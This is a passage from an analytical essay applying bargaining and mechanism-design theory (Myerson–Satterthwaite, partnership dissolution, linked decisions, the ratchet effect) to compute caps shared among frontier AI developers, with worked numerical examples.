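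Roger Myerson answered that question in 1979 with the revelation principle. For any negotiation in which each party follows its best strategy, a mediator could reach the same result by asking each party privately for its cost, working out what a party with that cost would have done, and imposing the outcome. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why the parties would answer honestly. If a party gained by lying to the mediator, it would also have gained in the original negotiation by acting as if its cost were different, so its strategy there couldn't have been its best. An analyst can therefore ignore offers, threats and bluffs, and study only "incentive-compatible" rules, under which honest reporting is each party's best choice. If no such rule produces a certain outcome, no form of bargaining will.

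A voluntary agreement also has to meet a participation constraint, which means each party must expect to do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it, given its own cost.

### Two possible costs

As before, the cap is 10 units, racing is worth 0, and each unit is worth 1 to both developers. Now each developer's restraint cost is either 2 or 6. Each developer knows its own cost, but knows only that the other's is 2 with probability q, independently of its own.

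| Costs | Probability | Probability if q = 0.8 | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 | q² | 0.64 | 6 |
| One 2, one 6 | 2q(1 − q) | 0.32 | 2 |
| Both 6 | (1 − q)² | 0.04 | −2 |

An ideal rule would produce a deal in the first two rows and none in the third. Two low-cost developers would get 5 units each, and each would gain 3. In a mixed pair, the high-cost developer needs at least 6 units. The rule would give it exactly 6, because giving it more would increase the reward for falsely claiming a high cost. The low-cost developer would get the other 4 units and gain 2.

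A low-cost developer that tells the truth gains 3 if its rival also has a low cost and 2 if it doesn't. If q is the probability that the rival has a low cost, the developer's expected gain is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. If it claims a cost of 6, it gets 6 units from a low-cost rival and gains 4, since its real cost is 2. Against a high-cost rival, both report high costs, so there is no deal and it gains nothing. Its expected gain from lying is therefore 4q. Telling the truth is at least as good as lying if 2 + q is at least 4q, which means that q is at most 2/3. Above that level, a high-cost rival is unlikely enough that lying has the higher expected gain.

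At q = 0.8, a low-cost developer gains 2.8 by being honest and 3.2 by bluffing. A rule that secures every worthwhile deal must therefore give each low-cost developer an expected gain of 3.2. This is its information rent, the extra gain a party needs to report its private information truthfully. Each developer has a low cost 80% of the time, so the rents average 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56 per developer, or 5.12 for both. The expected surplus is only 0.64 × 6 + 0.32 × 2 = 4.48, which is 0.64 too little to cover the rents however the developers divide the units.

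The remedy within a cap of 10 is to make bluffing riskier by giving a mixed pair its deal only with probability p. A low-cost developer then earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2p, or 2.4 + 0.4p, if it is honest and 0.8 × 4p, or 3.2p, if it bluffs. These are equal when p = 2.4/2.8 = 6/7, so the best rule leaves one in seven mixed pairs without a deal that both developers could have accepted. The average loss is 0.32 × 1/7 × 2 = 0.09, or about 2% of the surplus.

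That small loss depends on a difficult commitment. Once the reports show that a pair is mixed, both developers know that a deal worth 2 is available, yet one time in seven they have to walk away from it. If they expect to reopen the talks instead, bluffing becomes worthwhile again. Less careful rules do much worse:

| Rule at q = 0.8 | Low-cost pairs that sign | Mixed pairs that sign | Expected surplus |
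|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are known | All | All | 4.48 |
| Best truthful rule | All | 6 in 7 | 4.39 |
| 5 units each, take it or leave it | All | None | 3.84 |
| Nash's formula applied to reported costs | 66% | 42% | 2.80 |

In the last row, the developers report their costs and divide the cap as Nash's solution prescribes, so a report of 6 against a report of 2 earns 7 units. If the other developer were honest, a low-cost developer would earn 2.6 by telling the truth and 4 by bluffing that its cost is high. When both developers follow the same strategy, low-cost ones end up bluffing 58% of the time, and 44% of all talks collapse because both reports are high. A flat offer of 5 units each does better, even though it ignores restraint costs, because neither developer can gain by lying.

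Enlarging the pool removes the 2% loss as well. With e extra units, two low-cost developers each gain 3 + e/2, and the low-cost member of a mixed pair gains 2 + e. At q = 0.8, a low-cost developer gains 2.8 + 0.6e on average by being honest and still gains 3.2 by bluffing, because a high-cost claim still gets exactly 6 units. These are equal when e is two-thirds of a unit. But the extra compute goes to every pair that signs, which is 96% of all pairs, and saves deals for fewer than 5%. If harm grows in proportion to compute, the looser cap reduces total harm only if an uncapped race does more harm than 24 units of capped training.

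The best truthful rule also leaves high-cost developers with no gain from signing. Harsanyi and Selten's solution would rule it out, because that solution maximizes a product of the types' gains, which is zero if any type gains nothing. It would instead select a rule that secures fewer deals but gives high-cost developers some gain. In 1984 Myerson proposed a different solution, which replaces each type's true preferences with "virtual" ones that exaggerate how it differs from the types that might imitate it. The choice between such solutions is partly one of fairness, since a rule that secures more deals may leave less for developers whose costs really are high.

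### Why the problem rarely goes away

With two possible costs, honest reporting secured every worthwhile deal as long as q was at most 2/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such range exists when costs can take any value between two limits. They studied the seller of an object and a potential buyer. If each one's value for the object can lie anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap, no rule can get both to report truthfully, keep participation voluntary, use no outside money, and transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more.

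The proof works by adding up the information rents. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Moving the object whenever the buyer's value is higher produces an average gain of 1/6. A buyer with a value of 0.60 could report 0.59, get the object almost as often, and pay what a 0.59 buyer would pay. For it to report its true value, the rule must leave it better off than the 0.59 buyer by about 0.01 times its chance of trading, which equals its value. Adding up these small steps from zero, a buyer with value v needs a rent of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives the seller another 1/6. The rents total 1/3, twice what the trade produces, so an outsider would have to contribute 1/6.

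Without that money, the best possible rule lets the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It misses the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades, so it keeps 84% of the total gain. A simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied does equally well. Both sides name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Both sides misstate their values in this game, with a seller whose value is 0 asking for 1/4 and a buyer whose value is 1 offering only 3/4.

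A compute cap fits this theorem closely. B in effect buys A's restraint with the allowance A receives. A's cost is between 2 and 6. The most B can give without losing from the deal is 10 minus its own cost, which is between 4 and 8, so the ranges overlap. If every cost from 2 to 6 is equally likely, securing all the worthwhile deals requires average rents of 1.58 for each developer, or 3.17 in total, but the deals produce an average surplus of only 2.08. The shortfall is about half the surplus, compared with a seventh in the two-cost example at q = 0.8.

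A flat split remains a decent fallback. If each developer can take 5 units or refuse, they sign 56% of the time and keep 81% of the surplus. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) gives a general reason: when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, as it is here, parties with private information can still get at least half of the gains they would make if they knew everything. A cap of 12 units would avoid the problem, because any two developers would accept 6 each and nobody would have to ask about their costs, but it would allow a fifth more training than a cap of 10.

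Economists have found several exceptions to the theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that people's preferences simply add money to the value of the good, and finds that efficient trade is possible if those preferences don't respond too strongly to private information. The paper also lists older exceptions. Trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and it can be fully efficient if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party can cover any imbalance in the payments. About five leading developers are too few to make a large market, but a government could act as the third party.

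Another solution is to compel developers to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed an efficient rule that gets parties to report truthfully and needs no outside money, but some parties expect to lose by taking part. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, found that in public good problems, where everyone shares the benefit, whether bargaining is efficient depends closely on who holds which rights at the start. Some starting rights allow an efficient voluntary agreement, and others need only slight coercion. Lower risk from AI training is a public good of this kind, so a law that forced reluctant developers to take part might not have to impose large losses on them.

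### Waiting as proof of a high cost

Negotiators don't usually decide by lottery whether to sign, as the one-in-seven rule would require, but delay can serve the same purpose. If a deal loses 2% of its value with each month of waiting, making mixed pairs wait a little under eight months reduces that value by a seventh, which deters bluffing as well as the lottery did. A high-cost developer loses little by waiting because it gains little or nothing from signing, while a low-cost developer that imitates it gives up part of a larger gain.

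In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) modeled bargainers who choose how long to wait before replying and use the delay to show their strength. Delay remained in their model no matter how quickly the parties could reply, whereas in earlier models with a fixed interval between offers, it could vanish as the interval shrank.

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton 1992) extends this to a buyer and seller who are each unsure of the other's value. At first, neither makes an offer. The longer this lasts, the less each expects to gain, because someone with more to gain would have made an offer by now. Eventually, the one with more to gain makes an offer, and its timing reveals that party's value. The other either accepts at once or waits again and then makes a counter-offer, which the first accepts. They make at most two offers, and they trade whenever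 both would gain from a deal.

But waiting can destroy much of the deal's value. When the parties can reply quickly, a buyer with a smaller stake waits, under Cramton's formula, until the deal's value has fallen in the same proportion. A buyer who stands to gain half as much as the one just willing to accept the first offer must wait until the deal has lost half its value, which takes almost three years if it loses 2% a month. With a compute cap, training would continue uncapped during those years, and everyone exposed to the risks would share the harm from using delay as a signal.

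Cramton calls this one of many possible equilibria, so rational parties might bargain this way but need not. A developer that drags out the talks shows that it has little to gain from a deal, but a regulator can't tell from delay alone whether the reason is an urgent training run, confidence about winning the race, or a belief that the danger is low. Outside options can also interfere with the signal. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that a seller who can give up and sell elsewhere may end up worse off. The buyer can no longer use long delays to prove that its value is low, so buyers with high values become less willing to accept at once.

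### When developers already hold allowances

An efficient agreement is easier to reach if developers already hold shares of a cap and only have to move them to whoever needs them most. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who own an asset together and each privately know what it is worth to them. If they own equal shares and their values come independently from the same distribution, there is always a rule that lets the partner with the highest value buy out the others, with truthful reporting, voluntary participation and no outside money. No such rule exists if one partner owns the whole asset, which is Myerson and Satterthwaite's result.

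Shared ownership helps because a partner doesn't know in advance whether it will buy or sell. A seller wants to exaggerate the asset's value and a buyer wants to understate it. These incentives partly cancel out for a partner that could end up in either role.

Suppose there are two owners, and each one's value for the whole asset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Giving the asset to the owner with the higher value raises its expected worth from 1/2 to 2/3, so the surplus is 1/6 whatever the initial shares. An owner with a share r and a value equal to r expects to be neither a buyer nor a seller on average, so it has no reason to lie and needs no rent. An owner with a different value v needs a rent of (v − r)²/2. Averaged over all values and summed over both owners, the rents are (1 − 3r + 3r²)/3, which is 1/3 if one owner holds everything but only 1/12 if each holds half. Efficient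 reallocation is possible when the rents don't exceed the surplus, which is true for any initial split between about 79/21 and 21/79.

Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that achieves it. Suppose A and B each hold 5 units of a 10-unit cap, and a unit is worth 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B. Each bids for the whole cap, and the higher bidder takes it and pays the other the difference between the bids. If values are uniformly distributed, each developer's best bid is 5 times the square of its value per unit, so A bids 3.2 and B bids 0.8. A pays 2.4 for B's 5 units, which are worth 4 to A, so it gains 1.6. B receives 2.4 for units that were worth 2 to it, so it gains 0.4.

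The auction is voluntary only in that each developer expects to gain before it sees the other's bid. If a unit were worth 0.7 to B, B would bid 2.45 and receive 0.75 for units worth 3.5 to it. It would then want to back out, so both developers have to commit in advance. They also need enough cash. Every unit must be worth the same to a given developer, which is why a single winner takes everything. But some developers would value their tenth unit less than their first, and a regulator worried about monopoly might not want a single winner.

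Efficient trade is usually easier in larger groups. When values are uniformly distributed, it is possible from 58% of initial splits with two owners, 93% with four and 99% with six. With five owners, the largest can start with up to about 77% under Cramton and colleagues' condition. By Epoch AI's estimates, no developer held much more than a third of the five leading developers' combined compute at the end of 2025, so allowances based on past use would be well below that limit.

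The assumption that all values come from the same distribution is less plausible, since a company with many customers probably gets more from a unit of training than one with few. *Asymmetric partnerships* (2012) shows that when distributions differ, some initial split still permits efficient trade, but that split may be extremely unequal. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, find that equal shares are always among the best starting points when distributions are the same, but that the best shares are typically unequal when distributions differ.

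We can infer little from these results about whether developers would accept a cap. In them, a partner that refuses to trade keeps its share, whereas a developer that refuses a voluntary cap goes back to racing. The encouraging theorem therefore applies mainly to a cap that is already binding, such as one imposed by a government.

Cramton and colleagues also pointed out a problem with the US Federal Communications Commission's proposal to hand out cellular telephone licences by lottery. A lottery makes one applicant the sole owner, which is the worst starting point for later trade. The applicants would do better to treat their chances as shares and hold the auction before the draw.

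### When one developer's compute harms another

Unlike a partner in the partnership model, a developer that doesn't get the asset cares who does, because a rival's successful training run can take its customers or its lead.

If there are only two developers and each knows the harm the other would cause, trade still gives a unit of compute to the developer whose use produces the larger combined gain. Suppose a unit is worth 1 to A and 0.8 to B, but A's use of it would harm B by 0.5 and B's use would harm A by 0.1. B would pay up to 1.3 to have the unit instead of A, while A would pay only up to 1.1. B therefore gets it, and their combined gain is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

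With three developers, one can benefit when another pays to keep an allowance unused. Suppose an allowance is worth 5 to A, but its use would cause B and C losses of 3 each. Their combined loss of 6 exceeds A's gain, so the group would do better if the allowance stayed unused. But neither B nor C would pay 5 alone, and each would like the other to pay most of it. The economists Jehiel and Moldovanu found that bids in such markets partly reflect the wish to keep the good from a dangerous rival, and that some parties do best by staying out altogether, even though they still suffer the harm. *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, also by Jehiel and Moldovanu, presents a model in which the parties can resell the good and have no private information. Free resale led to equally good final outcomes whoever owned the good first, but those outcomes weren't always the best for the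 group.

Private information makes rivalry harder to deal with, because what one developer knows can change what an allowance is worth to another. Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu show in *Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade* that the effect on trade depends on whether one party's good news raises or lowers the other's value. Suppose A privately knows that its planned run would be very powerful. B then has more reason to keep allowance units away from A, so the units are worth more to B. This makes efficient trade harder, because if A is eager to buy, B learns that it should have asked for more. But A's good news could also mean that B's own run would find no customers. The units would then be worth less to B, and trade would be easier than it is without rivalry. Which effect is larger probably varies from one pair of developers to another.

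Fieseler and colleagues find that when values are linked in this way, a single owner and a single buyer can trade efficiently only in trivial cases, where everyone knows in advance who values the good more. Equal shares also do less to prevent inefficiency. Jehiel and Pauzner (2006), in *Partnership dissolution with interdependent values*, studied partnerships in which only one side is informed about what the asset is worth, and found that full efficiency is impossible in a wide class of cases.

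The most damaging result for a cap concerns developers with private information about several things. Suppose a run would earn A 4, and only A knows whether it would cost B 1 or 5. The pair should want the run to go ahead if the cost is 1 and stop if it is 5. But A earns 4 from the run either way, so payments based on its reports give it no reason to reveal the true cost. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that an efficient truthful rule exists only if the effect of a party's information on its own payoff lines up with its effect on everyone's payoffs. When that information has several dimensions, this happens only in special cases, such as when nobody's information affects anyone else's value. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (2005) reports an even stricter result. With information of this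 kind, generally no rule works if honesty must remain each party's best choice after it learns everything the others know.

Rivalry also affects how a developer fares if it refuses to sign. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, point out that a bidder's payoff from staying out depends on who gets the good instead, which the designer partly controls. A cap that gave a refusing developer's allowance to its closest rival would make refusing less attractive. It could therefore persuade a developer to sign without raising its allowance, but only if a developer that refused couldn't go on training outside the cap.

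### Inflated claims and the uniform rule

A regulator that doesn't want to run auctions or side payments may simply ask each developer how much compute it plans to use. The claims rules described earlier took those plans as given. In the earlier example, developers L, M and S planned to use 12, 6 and 2 units but had to share 8.

Under the proportional rule, L can raise its allowance from 4.8 to 5.5 units by claiming 18 units instead of 12. This reduces the allowances of its honest rivals, with M falling from 2.4 to 1.8 and S from 0.8 to 0.6. If all three inflate their claims by half, the allowances return to their original levels, so each developer has to exaggerate just to keep its allowance. Equal losses is even more vulnerable, because L's false claim would give it the entire cap of 8 units. Under the Talmud rule, L would gain nothing, but M could get 3.5 units instead of 3 by claiming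 9.

Equal awards gives L 3 units whether it claims 12 or 18. Sprumont (1991) studied this method as the uniform rule in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*. The rule sets a common ceiling, which is 3 units here. A developer at the ceiling gains nothing by claiming more, and it gets less if it claims less than the ceiling. A developer that wants less than the ceiling already gets exactly what it wants. Honesty is therefore the best choice whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess their rivals' plans.

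Sprumont proved that this is the only rule that is efficient, treats everyone alike and lets nobody gain by lying in this way. His standard of efficiency is weak, though, because when the good is scarce it requires only that nobody gets more than they want. Unlike the auction for partners, the rule doesn't send compute to the developer with the most valuable run.

The proof also assumes that each developer has a preferred amount and would be worse off with less or more. That could hold for a developer with limited chips, staff or power, if it had to pay for units it couldn't use. In a race, more compute may always help, so each developer's preferred amount would be the whole cap. All three developers would then truthfully claim 8 units and get 2.67 each. No developer could gain by lying, but only because the rule had become an equal split that ignored everyone's circumstances.

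Rivalry undermines honesty more directly, because Sprumont assumes that developers care only about their own allowances. S has no use for more than 2 units, but by claiming 3 it would get 2.67 and reduce L's allowance from 3 to 2.67. If slowing L down is worth more to S than the trouble of holding idle units, S will inflate its claim. A fee on each unit would make this tactic expensive. It would also give each developer a preferred amount again, because a developer would stop asking for units once the next one was worth less than the fee. Allowing resale at a price above the fee would undo both effects, since every developer would then want as many units as it could get.

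## Theory when restraint costs shift over time: future allowances as payment

A developer with no urgent training run this half-year may have one in the next. It can give another developer some of its allowance now in return for more later, so the two can trade without cash. These swaps let developers get more value from a fixed cap, but they depend on the developer that benefits first giving up allowance later as agreed.

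### Taking turns when costs are known

Suppose developers A and B share a cap of 10 units of compute per half-year, and everyone knows when each will need compute most. A unit is worth 3 to A in the first half-year, 1 in the second, 3 in the third, and so on. It is worth 1 to B in the first half-year, 3 in the second, 1 in the third, and so on.

If they always split the cap equally, A gets 5 units worth 3 each and then 5 units worth 1 each, for a total value of 20 over two half-years. B also gets 20. If each instead takes all 10 units in its busy half-year and none in its quiet one, each gets 30, which is 50% more value from the same amount of training.

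By the second half-year, A has already used B's share and now has to give up its own. If A insists on keeping its 5 units, it gains 5 immediately. B can then end the swaps, which returns both to equal splits.

Whether A keeps its word depends on how much weight it puts on the next half-year compared with this one. This weight, w, combines A's ordinary preference for earlier gains with the chance that the arrangement will still exist. By keeping its word, A gives up 5 in value now and gains 15 in the next half-year, when it gets 10 units instead of 5, each worth 3. This exchange repeats every year and is worth −5 + 15w to A each time, so A repays as long as w is at least 1/3. B faces the same calculation at the start, when it must give up 5 units before receiving anything.

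The threshold for w is the value of a unit in a quiet half-year divided by its value in a busy one. If a unit were worth only 1.5 times as much in a busy half-year as in a quiet one, w would have to be at least 2/3. Swapping 2 units at a time instead of 5 wouldn't help, because it would shrink the temptation and the reward by the same proportion.

The threshold also depends on how much a developer can gain by cheating and on the punishment. If A could use 10 units during B's turn before anyone stopped it, it would gain 10 instead of 5, and the threshold would rise to 0.56. If any refusal ended the cap and brought back a race worth 0 to both, the threshold would fall to 0.16. But the race would also hurt B, so A might doubt that B would carry out this threat.

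### What lowers the weight on the future

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to prevent repayment. A company whose investors want a 20% annual return weights the next half-year at about 0.91 of the current one. In the original example, it would repay as long as the arrangement had at least a 37% chance of surviving until then. If a busy half-year were worth only 1.5 times a quiet one, that chance would have to be at least 73%.

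A decisive lead is a greater danger because a developer that no longer fears its rivals has little reason to cooperate with them. A's turn might produce that lead. Suppose that giving A the whole cap adds a 20% chance that A pulls far enough ahead to stop cooperating, and that B would otherwise put a weight of 0.9 on the next half-year. B gives up 5 and expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 15 = 10.8 in return, a net gain of 5.8. B should refuse the swap if it would lose more than 29 (5.8 ÷ 0.2) from A's decisive lead. That threshold is slightly less than the value of a single full turn, and a company's loss from losing the race could be far larger.

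Tingley studies this kind of problem in bargaining between parties whose strength may change. A party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Conflict can then become more likely when the parties are more likely to keep dealing with each other, because the party that expects to weaken cares more about the bad terms it will face.

The prospect of a new government can lower the weight both developers put on future allowances. If an election might bring in leaders who would repeal the cap or redistribute the allowances, a developer that lends units before the vote may never get them back. Developers would then have good reason to swap just after an election and to stop as the next one approached.

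A fixed end date causes a related problem. If the cap expires after the fourth half-year, A has no reason to give up its units in the fourth. B foresees this and won't lend in the third, so A won't repay in the second, and B won't lend in the first. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, doesn't think this kind of unravelling matters much in practice, because it can disappear if the parties don't know which period will be the last. A cap that ends when developers meet a safety condition might therefore support swaps better than one that ends on a known date, as long as the end never seems too close.

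### Why a long future also makes terms harder to settle

Although a longer future helps in the ways described so far, Fearon's main argument is that it also encourages the parties to bargain harder over the terms. In his model, two countries first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Once they agree, each can keep the deal or cheat. If one cheats, both stop cooperating for good once the other finds out.

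A deal is easier to sustain without outside enforcement when the parties care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from cheating, and lose a lot if cooperation ends. Lopsided deals between equally strong parties are harder to sustain because the party with the smaller share has less to lose. Suppose a deal produces total benefits of 1 a year, a party that cheats gains 2 a year until caught, and each party loses 1 a year if the deal collapses. If both put a weight of one half on the next half-year, Fearon's formula shows that an equal deal holds if cheating is detected within six months, while a 90–10 deal holds only if it is detected within about four.

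None of this matters until one party concedes the better deal. Each holds out hoping the other will give in first, and both go without the benefits of cooperation while they wait. If they expect a deal to last, the better terms will benefit whoever gets them for many years, so holding out is more attractive. Patient parties also lose less by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, getting the better deal is worth 20% more than conceding it, and both countries discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome consistent with rational play, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. If they discounted the future by only 5% a year, the average delay would double.

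The result also holds when neither party knows how costly delay is for the other. In Fearon's version with hidden costs, halving the discount rate doubles how long every type of party is willing to wait.

Developers might argue over whether the one that borrows allowance first must repay it unit for unit or with interest. They have less reason to hold out for better terms if the terms will last two years rather than twenty. Fearon finds that talks end sooner on average when the benefits last only a limited time. A short agreement is therefore easier to reach, but repayment becomes less reliable as the agreement nears its end.

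The case for longer delays is inconclusive. The parties in Fearon's model can choose between only two deals, while developers could divide a cap in many ways. Rubinstein's model, which allows any division, predicts immediate agreement however patient the parties are. Models with private information give different predictions about how long talks will last.

Fearon also cites several studies in which fear of cheating played little part in international negotiations. He warns that countries rarely negotiate seriously unless they already expect they can enforce a deal. The studies are therefore weak evidence that developers sharing a compute cap would repay each other.

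### Paying with future shares when costs are hidden

Taking turns was simple because everyone knew whose half-year was busy. Now suppose each developer has an even chance of being busy in any half-year, whatever happened before, and only that developer knows whether it is. A unit is still worth 3 to a busy developer and 1 to a quiet one. At the start of each half-year, both developers say whether they are busy. If only one says it is, it gets all 10 units. Otherwise, each gets 5.

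A claim always adds 5 units to a developer's allowance, raising it from 0 to 5 if the other developer also claims and from 5 to 10 if the other doesn't. Those 5 units are worth 15 to a busy developer but only 5 to a quiet one. If claiming means giving up nothing, both developers will always claim, and the resulting equal split will give an average total value of 20 per half-year. If claiming means giving up something worth between 5 and 15, only busy developers will claim, and the average rises to 25.

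The developers can pay this cost with future allowances. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) analyzes such payments in a cartel. In each period, every firm privately learns its production cost and then sets a public price. The cartel earns most if the lowest-cost firm makes the sales, but the others must agree to step aside. In the most profitable schemes, high-cost firms give up sales now and get a larger expected market share later. A high-cost firm is like a quiet developer, since it loses less by letting another go first.

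The best time to repay is when both developers are busy or both are quiet, because a unit of compute is then worth the same to each and moving it wastes nothing. In Athey and Bagwell's model, equally efficient firms likewise shift market share between themselves, depending on who gained earlier. If costs can take only a finite number of values, sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as they would if all costs were known.

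Patience matters partly because a developer may take a long time to give back the compute it owes. In the compute example, A can give up at most 5 units in a half-year when both developers make the same claim, and their claims match only half the time. If A is busy three times in a row while B is quiet, the amount A owes grows faster than A can give it back.

This method also needs a record of how much compute each developer got. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico studied collusive schemes that treat all firms alike in every period, so no firm can gain a larger future share by giving up sales now. The best such scheme often keeps the price the same whatever firms' current costs are. The equivalent for a compute cap would be an equal split every half-year. If developers could hide how much of a shared cap they used, nobody would know whom to repay, and an equal split might be the best they could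 do.

### When one developer is always busier

Future shares work as payment only if a developer's needs change. Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, studied firms whose costs tend to stay the same from one period to the next. They considered an "odd-even" scheme in which firms announce their costs in odd periods and the low-cost firm gets a large share of the market. In even periods, that firm's share falls just enough to make lying unprofitable.

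The scheme improves on equal sharing when costs sometimes change and firms are patient enough. But if costs rarely change, the firm that takes over in the even period is usually still the high-cost one, and much of the benefit disappears. When costs persist, firms also have another reason to mislead each other, because today's announcement affects what rivals believe tomorrow.

If costs never change, patient firms usually do best by sharing the market equally, regardless of their costs. The proof requires a condition on the distribution of costs, which a uniform distribution meets. Without that condition, firms may do better by accepting low prices for a while to reveal their costs, then giving larger market shares to those with lower costs.

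A compute cap would probably have to deal with both temporary and lasting differences in how much companies value compute. Two similar companies may be ready to train at different times, and swaps suit that case well. But a company with far more customers than its rival may value compute more in every half-year, so it would keep borrowing and never reach a period when repaying was easy. Initial allowances or cash payments would have to account for that lasting difference.

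### A fixed budget of claims

A simpler way to discourage false claims is to limit the number of claims each developer can make. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved that such limits can solve a wide range of problems with private information if the parties face many similar decisions.

Their method makes each party report its preferences for all the decisions, and each possible report must appear as often as that preference is expected to occur. If each developer is busy half the time, it must claim urgency in exactly half the rounds. A developer can still claim urgency falsely in one round, but that leaves it one fewer claim for a round in which it really is busy. It therefore has no reason to lie about which rounds matter most to it.

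Jackson and Sonnenschein apply the method to Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem of a buyer and a seller with private values. In one example, the seller's value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so when the two bargain over many separate objects, the seller must report each value for one-fifth of them. As the number of objects grows, the share of correct decisions approaches 100%. The method needs no cash, and a party that reports as truthfully as its reporting quota allows gets close to its intended payoff whatever the others do.

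With few rounds, the main weakness is bad luck. Suppose the cap lasts four half-years and each developer can make two claims. A developer has exactly two busy half-years with probability 6/16. It has one or three with probability 8/16, which leaves one half-year with the wrong claim, and zero or four with probability 2/16, which leaves two. The average is 0.75 wrong claims over four rounds, or 19%, and 2.5 over 40 rounds, or 6%. A developer can achieve these averages without knowing its future by answering honestly until it runs out of one kind of answer and then giving the other.

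| Rule | Rounds with a wrong claim | Average value of the cap per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | No claims | 20.0 |
| Budget over 4 rounds | 19% | 23.1 |
| Budget over 12 rounds | 11% | 23.9 |
| Budget over 40 rounds | 6% | 24.4 |
| Needs are known | None | 25.0 |

Even four rounds achieve 63% of the possible improvement over an equal split, and 40 rounds achieve 87%. The error falls slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper, but the main theorem still holds. For bargaining between two parties, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined method whose losses shrink exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

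### Why frontier AI offers few rounds

Forty half-year rounds would take 20 years, and developers may not expect a cap to last nearly that long. Shorter rounds would help only a little, because a developer that is busy in March is probably still busy in April. Forty monthly rounds would fit in just over three years, but if a busy spell usually lasts about six months, they contain only about seven independent draws of how busy a developer is, and the error is closer to 15%.

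Impatience further reduces the number of useful rounds. With a weight of 0.9 on each following half-year, the entire future counts for as much as 10 half-years would without discounting. With a weight of one half, it counts for only 2. A quiet developer must also decide whether to save its last claim. Using the claim now is worth 5, while a developer that saves it can expect 5 units worth an average of 2 each in the next half-year. Saving is worthwhile only if the weight is at least one half. This is higher than the 1/3 needed for taking turns because the developer can't be sure it will be busy next time.

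The theorem also assumes that the rounds resemble each other. Suppose two AI developers expect the last year of a cap to matter far more than the first, perhaps because they expect much more capable models by then. Both would save their claims for that year, make them at the same time and end up with equal splits.

Choosing the right budget may be harder still. If A is busy in three-quarters of the half-years but can claim to be busy in only half of them, its claims will be wrong at least 25% of the time on average, however long the cap lasts. A will say it needs a larger budget, but so will developers that don't need one. Giving every developer the same budget avoids this dispute but ignores lasting differences between them.

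Developers must also not be able to choose which rounds they join. Jackson and Sonnenschein let parties reject the whole set of decisions after seeing the outcome, and their result still holds because parties rarely do so when there are many decisions. If parties could opt out of individual decisions, some could gain by lying and then opting out selectively. Under a compute cap, a developer could use its claims early and quit before its rivals used theirs.

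### The ratchet effect

A regulator could try to correct the budgets by watching how developers behave, but a developer that expects this will behave differently. Managers in centrally planned economies faced the same situation. If a factory produced more than expected, planners demanded more the next year, so managers held output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* notes that it also arises when a salesperson's quota depends on past sales.

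*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner and a firm over two periods. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner offers a payment scheme, observes the firm's output and then offers a new scheme for the second period. If the firm reveals high productivity, the second scheme leaves it no profit.

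A productive firm therefore compares what it loses now by producing less with the later profit it can keep by passing as unproductive. If it loses little by hiding, it always hides. If it would lose more than it could gain later, it reveals its productivity. In between, it hides some of the time, so the planner cannot be sure whether a firm with low output is unproductive.

The same reasoning applies to a developer with a low restraint cost. Suppose A's cost will be the same for two half-years, either 2 or 6, and each unit of allowance is worth 1. The regulator wants to give A the smallest allowance it will accept. If A's cost is 2 but it passes as a high-cost developer, it gets 6 units and gains 4 in each half-year. If it reveals its true cost, it will get only 2 units in the second half-year and gain nothing.

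At a weight of one half, a low-cost developer gains 4 + 2 = 6 by lying. To make honesty worthwhile, the regulator must offer 8 units in the first half-year to a developer that reports a low cost, which raises the information rent from 4 to 6. But this higher offer gives a developer whose cost really is 6 a reason to lie, because it could claim a low cost, take the 8 units and leave the agreement before the second half-year, gaining 2.

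Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found a stronger result in a related model. When the planner or regulator updates the scheme after seeing the first period's results, no first-period scheme can get every firm to reveal its type, and many firms with different abilities behave alike.

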